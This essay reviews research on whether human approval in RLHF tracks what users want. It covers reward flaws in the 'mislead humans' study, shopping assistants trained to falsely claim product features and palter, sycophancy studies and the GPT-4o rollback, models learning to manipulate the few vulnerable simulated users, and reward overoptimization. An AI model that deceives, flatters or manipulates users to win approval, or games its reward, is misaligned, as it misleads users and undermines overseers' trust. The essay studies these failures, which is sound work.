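In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems they found in this work's code while trying to build on it. On the reading task, neither reward model received the story. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true.

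The model in training was not much better off, because the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical passage. Using GPT-4o, another language model, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer, and gets no extra reward for it, can improve its score only by arguing more persuasively. When they repeated the original training, their model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, which suggests that it had stopped trying to answer the question.

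They then reran the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with full stories for both models. They used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because the original could not process texts that long. They also told the language model to reason before answering, and gave the reward model instructions that distinguished real quotations from invented ones. Accuracy rose to more than 70% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

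The full stories seem to account for most of that gain. When Chandna and colleagues kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. But the pattern that had worried Wen and colleagues, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. So the new model or the new instructions must have removed it, but the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

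They reran only this one setup and did no human study, so it is unclear whether the remaining wrong answers, a little under 30% of all answers, had become more convincing to people. Even if raters accepted 70% of them, as in the original study, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions, compared with roughly 23% before training and 35% after it in the original experiment. Training that improves accuracy can therefore reduce the number of wrong answers that raters accept, even if each one is more persuasive.

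In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the flawed rewards as part of the design. They wanted to imitate real supervision, where people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. They still consider the deception unintended because they neither told the models to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded deception, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

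The first part of the reply has some merit. A person with three minutes and a 5,000-token passage can't fully tell whether an answer is correct, and a reward model without the passage is an extreme case of the same problem. Other cases could be closer to that extreme, such as when a user asks about a subject they know nothing about. An appendix to the original paper also lists the reward model's inputs, so a careful reader could have noticed that the passage wasn't among them.

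I find the defence of the shortened stories much weaker. The usual worry about RLHF is that a system able to give a right answer will learn to give a pleasing one instead, but in this experiment the system mostly couldn't give a right answer. A company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them in full.

The human results still hold, because they don't depend on how the arguments were produced. When a model had learned to write arguments that sounded right, people who had the passage accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers. This is strong evidence against premise 3 when people read long texts in a hurry. But the reading experiments are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

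The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain the programming model to find out. The reward was also narrower than ordinary human feedback, since it consisted of two simple tests. The experiment shows that training a model to pass the checks people tend to make produces programs that get past people who make those checks. This matters because many real reviewers do little more than run a few simple cases.

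### An assistant that knows more than the buyer

A model that has the right information can also learn to mislead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied assistants in a simulated online shop in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speaking without caring whether what one says is true. The shopper sees three products and their prices, and asks for a particular feature. The assistant also has a list of each product's features. Across 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or showed neither.

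This is close to Lang and colleagues' silent log. The shopper can't see the list, so a false yes and a true yes look the same. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, and used a language model to sort what each assistant had claimed. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

| What the assistant's list showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
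|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. The three situations were equally common in the test, so without an answer from the model, a shopper would have put the chance that the list confirmed the feature at one in three. A yes from Llama-3-8b raised that chance to 73% before training but only to 39% afterwards, so after training a yes gave the shopper almost no information.

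The bottom row matters most to the dispute over the reading results. In these cases the assistant had the correct information and still claimed the opposite about two-thirds of the time, so a lack of information can't fully explain the misleading answers. It did make things worse, though, since false claims were more common when the list didn't include the relevant information.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply become confused about the products. They asked it directly whether a product had the feature and measured the probability it gave to "yes," which they treated as its belief. They then calculated

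Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs exactly and 1 when the two are unrelated. Because the index uses an absolute value, a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it. The probability of a single word is a rough measure of belief, but the conclusion fits the size of the change in what the assistants claimed.

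The evidence about people is weaker. More than 80% of the trained assistant's replies got the top satisfaction rating, a large increase, but Liang and colleagues don't specify whether people or language models gave those ratings. They took the trained models from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which reports both simulations and human experiments. The comparison of claims with the product list is sound either way, but the satisfaction figure doesn't prove that real shoppers enjoyed being misled.

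This study and the rerun of the reading task probably had different results because of what the source of the reward could check. Training made the answers more accurate once the reward model had the story, whereas in the shop, the person whose satisfaction counted couldn't see the list, and training made the answers less accurate. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different tasks and methods, but Lang and colleagues' theory would predict this pattern. Before trusting a reward, developers can ask whether the person or model that supplied it had the information needed to tell a good answer from a bad one.

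### Misleading without saying anything false

False claims about a product are easy to count because the researchers can check its features. Liang and colleagues also looked for four subtler kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric (fluent language with no content), weasel words (such as "many experts say"), unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). All four became more common after RLHF. In the shop, the increases ranged from 27% for weasel words to 58% for paltering. On two other sets of prompts, one about a wide range of advice and one about politics, the increases were between 4% and 10%.

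These counts are less reliable than the data on feature claims, because a language model, o3-mini, did the labelling and people find the categories hard to apply. When 1,200 participants judged a sample of answers, their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. o3-mini matched the majority of participants 70–90% of the time. Another 300 participants read o3-mini's reasoning before judging, and agreed with it about nine times in ten. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced these participants.

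The low agreement is evidence about premise 3. If people who have just read a definition of paltering can't agree on whether an answer contains it, ordinary raters are unlikely to penalize paltering reliably.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each of the four habits was associated with worse purchases, holding the other three fixed. Padding an answer with empty rhetoric may raise its rating without improving it, but it made no measurable difference to purchases in this shop before or after training. On the paper's scale of how well a purchase served the buyer, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after training, the largest of the four.

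In one scenario, a shopper asks for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The assistant's list shows the filter on two models and gives no filter type for the third, which is the cheapest. Before training, the assistant correctly recommends the cheaper of the two models with the filter. After training, it recommends the cheapest model as one that "may meet your requirement," and points out that it has a cord, so the battery can't run out, and no bag to change. A rater who checked the claims about the cord and the bag would find both correct. The rater would find the problem only by noticing that the assistant never confirmed that the model has a HEPA filter.

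## Approval at the moment and judgement later

Dana liked the angry email on Thursday night, but by Friday lunchtime she wished she hadn't sent it. Premise 4, that raters would stand by their approval later, holds only if such reversals are rare. They can happen even without a hidden error, when people approve of an answer they fully understand and later think worse of it.

### Pleasing answers and persuasive errors

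Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose Dana had first asked whether she was right to be furious, and the assistant had replied that her anger was justified and that she deserved better colleagues. She would see that the assistant had taken her side and like the reply for that reason. If someone pointed out that the assistant had simply agreed with her, she might give the same rating again. By contrast, the students who accepted persuasive but faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment would presumably have rejected them as soon as someone showed them a failing test.

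The two can occur together, as when an assistant drops a correct answer because the user objects, and the user leaves believing a wrong one.

Some definitions of sycophancy include a motive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word has traditionally implied calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human agent. The paper also identifies five main ways researchers measure sycophancy in language models, and criticises the field for not checking how people perceive the answers. Defining sycophancy by its effect avoids the question of what a model is aiming at, but someone still has to judge when agreement goes too far.

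### How much of it comes from ratings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic evidence that ratings encourage sycophancy. They tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all five. They also found that, in existing preference data, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimising answers to score highly with a preference model sometimes made them less truthful.

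A preference for agreement isn't always a mistake, because users are often right. The comparison between sycophantic and correct answers is better evidence of a mistake, but it doesn't show why raters chose the sycophantic answer. Some may have believed it, which would count against premise 3, while others may have suspected it was wrong and enjoyed it anyway.

Ratings are also unlikely to be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. These stages ran from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, through training on example answers and on preferences, to release. Base models rarely gave up a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did so. These included versions trained only on example answers,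 so the habit can appear before any training on preferences. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up answers they had held firmly as often as ones they had held loosely.

### Flattering advice

Personal advice is a good place to look for sycophancy without factual error, because many personal questions have no answer to check. Almost a third of American teenagers use AI for "serious conversations", according to Stanford Report (2026). In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) use "social sycophancy" to mean replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. An AI may tell a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them, which flatters the user while contradicting what they said.

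The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. In the version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title, models did so 49% more often than people. That figure covers three sets of prompts, some of which deserve more trust than others.

On 3,027 general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and models endorsed it 48% more often (apparently percentage points). The models' rate counts only replies that took a clear stand, about 900 for a typical model. On statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear stand.

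The third set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected 2,000 posts where the forum's verdict went against the writer, and models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Choosing a verdict at random would have given a rate of about 50%, so this result can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement.

The experiments on people are more informative about approval. In two of them, with 1,605 participants in total, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI system had written it. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of flattering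 replies compared with critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying stated author | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

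Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. So the flattering replies, which people rated more highly, left them less inclined to repair the relationship.

In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from enjoying flattery and how much from disliking criticism. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably in their own conflict, and they had good grounds for giving a low rating to a chatbot that kept insisting otherwise. The imagined conflicts partly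 avoid this problem, since the forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong.

People who believed that an AI system had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who believed a person had, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. A reply can therefore get a lower rating and still have the same influence. Participants in the live experiment also described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many of them liked the agreement without recognising it as bias. Fortune (2026) reports that Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said sycophantic replies affect even users who recognise the sycophancy. The experiment on stated authorship supports a narrower claim, because knowing that a machine wrote a reply is different from noticing that the reply is flattering.

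For premise 4, the main gap is that participants gave their ratings straight away and the researchers didn't ask for them again later. Flattery had also made participants surer that they were right, so many might have given the same rating a month later.

### The GPT-4o update

Giving such ratings more weight in training can make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

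OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

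A small invented example illustrates how this can happen. Say the main signal scores a frank reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal gets a share w of the total weight, the frank reply's lead is

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w

Training favours frankness when w is below 0.4 and flattery when it is above. Several small changes that each shift some weight away from the main signal could therefore seem harmless individually but together reverse the result.

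The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release. In A/B tests, a small share of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, and those who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

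The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. They measured thumbs-up ratings, which the update had used to train the model, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that learns to flatter for approval will do well on a test that measures approval. In this account, only the expert testers picked up a hint of the problem, and they were judging the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, not only by whether they liked it.

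OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the release and started restoring the previous model the next day. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying new models early. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good. In its earlier post, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

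This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. It also doesn't report whether the users who had liked the model in the A/B tests changed their minds. The episode is good evidence that a developer can mistake approval for quality, but weaker evidence that the users who approved came to regret it.

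### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

Anthropic has looked for regret more directly in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results.

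Severe potential was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

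Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought. In some of the worst cases, users described being followed by networks of conspirators and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In most of the conversations, users had asked for the validation, verdict or script they received, and few pushed back.

The researchers applied the same labels to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. The share fell well below average when the transcript suggested that users had actually taken on value judgements or actions that weren't their own, but stayed above average when it suggested they had adopted a false belief.

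One group of about 50 conversations resembles Dana's case. People sent their partners, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

The study compared one set of conversations with another and didn't follow the same people over time, so these figures don't show that people approved of advice, acted on it, and then changed their minds. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret. A user who has just typed that Claude made them do something stupid is likely to press thumbs-down, so the low ratings follow in part from how the researchers chose the cases. People who sent a message that Claude had drafted and were pleased with the outcome wouldn't have counted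 as harmed. The result shows that some people regret following such advice and that ratings sometimes record this, but not how often people who follow it regret doing so.

The exception for false beliefs matters more for premise 4. If Claude wrongly persuades someone that a neighbour is spying on them, they may cancel plans, confront the neighbour, and still be grateful for the help. Unless somebody convinces them otherwise, they will give the same thumbs-up if asked again in a year. Waiting helps only when the person learns something from the consequences. Cheng and colleagues' participants may have been in a milder version of this position, since the reply they were rating had also changed how they saw the conflict.

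Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the conversations after a smaller language model had screened out those that seemed irrelevant. Opus's labels were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. This is a forgiving test because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a label of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The ratings are also self-selected. Anthropic notes that people tend to report conversations that went notably well or badly, and these may differ from ordinary ones in ways unrelated to disempowerment.

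Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would pass users' tastes on to a system in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that tended to draw out disempowering replies and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then took groups of replies of increasing size and picked the reply in each group that the preference model scored highest. For comparison, they repeated the selection with two hypothetical models, one that avoided disempowering replies whenever possible and one that chose them whenever possible. If half of all replies were disempowering, the first model would select a disempowering reply from a group of four about 6% of the time, and the second about 94%.

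The real preference model selected disempowering responses at close to the rate expected from random picking, so it didn't amplify disempowerment as the thumbs-up data might lead one to fear. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, which may have counteracted users' tastes. But it didn't reduce disempowerment either, so a developer who relied on it would need another way to do that. The labels in this test were noisy, and the researchers think the true effect could be smaller than they measured.

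### When only a few users are easily misled

Severe cases are rare, but that is less reassuring if models can learn to treat some users differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behaviour. In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist and could earn approval by encouraging a user's bad habits. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest.

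Average approval can hide this almost completely. If all of the 2% switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up and nobody else changed, overall approval would rise by two percentage points. A test like the one OpenAI ran before its April release would show a slightly more popular model.

The researchers also tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies before training. These safeguards helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Language models played the users throughout, and a real person's susceptibility may be harder to detect from a few messages. The experiments show that training on user feedback can produce this behaviour, but we can't infer from them how often it does so in commercial systems, where feedback is one signal among several.

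### When experience doesn't correct the rater

People can also misjudge how much time an AI system saves them, even after using it for weeks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

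A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believed AI had saved 20% of the time would have thought the task needed about 149 minutes without it. The programmers did each task only once, so they never saw the unaided time that would have corrected them. Much personal advice is hard to judge for the same reason. If Dana had taken a diplomatic approach and Tom had still been upset, she would never have learned how much worse the angry email would have been.

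The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a larger follow-up begun in August 2025. Programmers from the original trial now seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges included a small slowdown. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. METR thought the tools were probably speeding up work more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

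The programmers may have been reluctant because they had discovered how useful the tools had become. Their reluctance may also partly reflect that work feels easier with AI, which is a real benefit but different from finishing sooner. The follow-up can't separate these explanations, so the original trial remains the clearer evidence that satisfied, experienced users can be wrong about the direction of an effect.

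### Whether to ask again later

Developers could instead collect ratings later, once people have had time to think and have seen what happened. This would have worked for Dana if the developer had waited until Friday afternoon. The *RLHS* paper, from which Liang and colleagues took their shopping assistants, proposes a faster version in which the rater sees a simulation of the consequences before giving a rating. In its experiments, training on these ratings served users' goals better than training on immediate ones. It's fairly easy to simulate a buyer finding out whether the vacuum cleaner has the filter, but much harder to simulate what an email will do to a friendship.

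Later judgements have problems too. Few people would answer a message about a conversation from last month, and those with a grievance might be the most likely to. Other events will also have affected the outcome by then. Developers may prefer measures that are easier to collect, such as whether users return, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to the system that flattered them. A company that treated return visits as a sign of long-term satisfaction could therefore reward the flattery it was trying to remove.

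A deeper objection is that respecting people means respecting the choices they make now. Dana is an adult, and on Thursday night the decision to send the email was hers. An assistant that refused because a calmer Dana would disapprove would be putting a prediction about her above her own decision. It would also have to choose which later Dana to consult, since she might judge the email differently on Friday morning, at lunch and ten years later. Sharma and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that replacing a user's judgement with a system's risks disempowering the user, even when the aim is to help. They also accept that the high ratings in their data may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself.

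The objection is strong against a system that overrules its users, but much weaker against a developer who uses later ratings to learn which earlier ratings to trust. The assistant can still write Dana's email when she insists. The later ratings might change whether it also mentions that she has heard only one side of the story, and she is free to ignore that. Respecting people's present choices is also not a reason to flatter them when they have asked for an opinion. Many of the users in the Claude conversations asked whether they were in the wrong, and an assistant that says no because they will like the answer hasn't given them what they asked for.

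Some people know that they want comfort. Someone who has just lost a job may ask an assistant to be kind tonight and leave the lessons for another day. If they later wish it had been blunter, it isn't clear that the later wish should count for more than the original request.

Developers who ask for a second rating could therefore also ask why it changed. If Dana lowers her rating because she has learned about the slide, the new rating is better evidence of her informed preference. If only her mood has changed, the developer has two sincere ratings and no general reason to prefer the second.

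## What happens to the link when a system is trained hard on approval

Ratings cover only the outputs that people have seen, but training on those ratings changes what a system produces. Premise 5 is that the link between approval and what people want still holds after this change. The link can fail even when every rater is careful and well informed, because a reward model has to extrapolate from their ratings to outputs unlike any they have rated.

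### Where training on approval has helped

Summarisation provided some of the best early evidence for premise 5. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with models that imitated the summaries people write of their own Reddit posts, then trained them on about 65,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred the smaller trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times its size. The larger trained model won about 65% of the time even after the researchers adjusted for summary length.

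Raters also scored accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, and the trained models did better on all three. The larger model could also summarise news articles without any training on news, almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. These results suggest that the models had learned more than how to please one group of raters, which the earlier figures alone could not rule out.

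In a 2019 project, raters liked summaries copied from the source and often disagreed with the researchers, and the model learned to copy. To get better ratings, Stiennon and colleagues later trained their raters and gave them regular feedback. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

InstructGPT is stronger evidence because OpenAI tested it on more than people's preferences. It did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, and on tasks that should have relied only on the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred its answers about as often as those who had.

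Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and training on approval made the model worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tasks. Mixing in more of GPT-3's original text-prediction training greatly reduced these declines without lowering raters' preference for the model.

### Whether ratings rank newer models as tests do

A more recent check of premise 5 compares how people's ratings and independent tests rank models. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides one small case. It tested how 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, handled stored facts about a user. A model could fail by bringing a fact into an unrelated conversation, or by agreeing with the user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. Another language model graded the replies.

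Six people then gave 150 ratings covering eight of the models, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the models on each failing. The correlation between a model's human ranking score and its automated failure rate was −0.90 for unrelated facts and −0.88 for sycophancy, so models that people rated higher tended to fail less often.

With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to −0.98 by a standard calculation. The models' failure rates on unrelated facts also ranged from 4% to 91%, which made them easier to rank. And the two measures weren't fully independent, because the researchers chose the grading model partly for its agreement with human scores.

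The larger limitation is that people ranked the models separately on each failing, whereas a thumbs-up rates the whole answer. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the tests that required it to use a helpful memory, but it failed every sycophancy test at least once in three attempts. A user who enjoys being remembered might still rate the model very highly. The study therefore supports asking people about specific failings more than it supports relying on general approval.

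Stiennon and colleagues found that a proxy can also become less accurate as models change. ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary, matched raters' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-only models. On summaries from models trained on human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Nobody had trained these models to score well on ROUGE, but their summaries had changed, and word overlap no longer tracked which ones were better.

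### Why selection weakens a proxy

Training on a proxy adds another problem, usually called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Random error alone can mildly weaken the link between approval and quality. Suppose an output's approval equals its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A system produces 100 outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest approval.

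Approval has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, which makes the winner's expected approval 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of a high score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77, and the rest of its approval is a lucky error. In general, with normal distributions, the share of the winner's approval that reflects quality is

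variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

A developer who could choose by quality directly would get 2.51, so relying on approval loses about 30% of the possible gain. That percentage stays the same however many outputs the developer chooses from. Each tenfold increase in outputs adds some quality, but less than the last. A perfect proxy would show the same slowdown, because better outputs are rarer.

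Other kinds of error can make quality fall. Suppose a reward model scores quality perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points. With 100 outputs, there is a 90% chance that none has the fault, in which case the highest-scoring output is the best one. With 10,000, about ten have the fault, and the one with the largest bonus scores highest whatever its quality. The table shows the averages for the highest-scoring output in both cases.

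| Number of outputs | Approval, normal error | Quality, normal error | Quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to 100 outputs, the reward model with the rare fault is the better of the two. A developer who tested both in that range would choose it, and would then get much worse results when selecting from more outputs.

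*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are rare but far more likely than under a normal distribution. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of outputs above a reward threshold returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks about as fast as the normal distribution's, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

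In the heavy-tailed case, selection achieves nothing, but the system ends up no worse than it began. Systematic error can do more damage. Suppose an answer L hundred words long has a quality of 4L − L². Raters compare answers of up to 100 words, and over that range quality rises from 0 to 3, so the reward model learns to give 3 points for every hundred words. Training then pushes the system to 500-word answers, which earn a reward of 15 but have a quality of −5. Quality is highest at 200 words, where it reaches 4.

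Real reward models have shown a bias of this kind. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether others could recognise the improved version. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Tracking how quality rises and falls would take an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. Their gold standard was a reward model from the InstructGPT project with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels,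 then optimised a language model against each one and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest, as in the worked example. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

The researchers compared different amounts of optimisation by measuring how far the system had moved from its starting point. The penalty in InstructGPT's training used the logarithm of how much more likely an answer is under the new model than under the starting one. The average of this logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If training makes a model always give an answer that it used to give one time in ten, the KL is log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n sampling,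 the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 when n is 100.

Gao and colleagues used the square root of KL as their distance, d. This is convenient partly because, in every row of the worked example's table, expected approval with normally distributed error is between 1.8 and 1.9 times d, so approval and quality both rise in nearly a straight line. Any downward bend in a plot of quality against d therefore suggests something worse than normally distributed random error.

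They found a bend with both methods. These formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from its starting level:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. Each method has its own α and β, and this β is unrelated to the size of InstructGPT's penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, then falls back to zero when d is 5. Halving β doubles both the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

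Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using terms from Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Regressional Goodhart is the loss from random error, which makes the gold score climb more slowly than the reward. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a reward model fails on outputs unlike its training data, as in the example about length. Gao and colleagues think this mostly explains β.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

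Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. In reinforcement learning, α was roughly the same for all of them while β fell steadily with size, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

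The size of the language model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance. These models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

### What the gold standard leaves out

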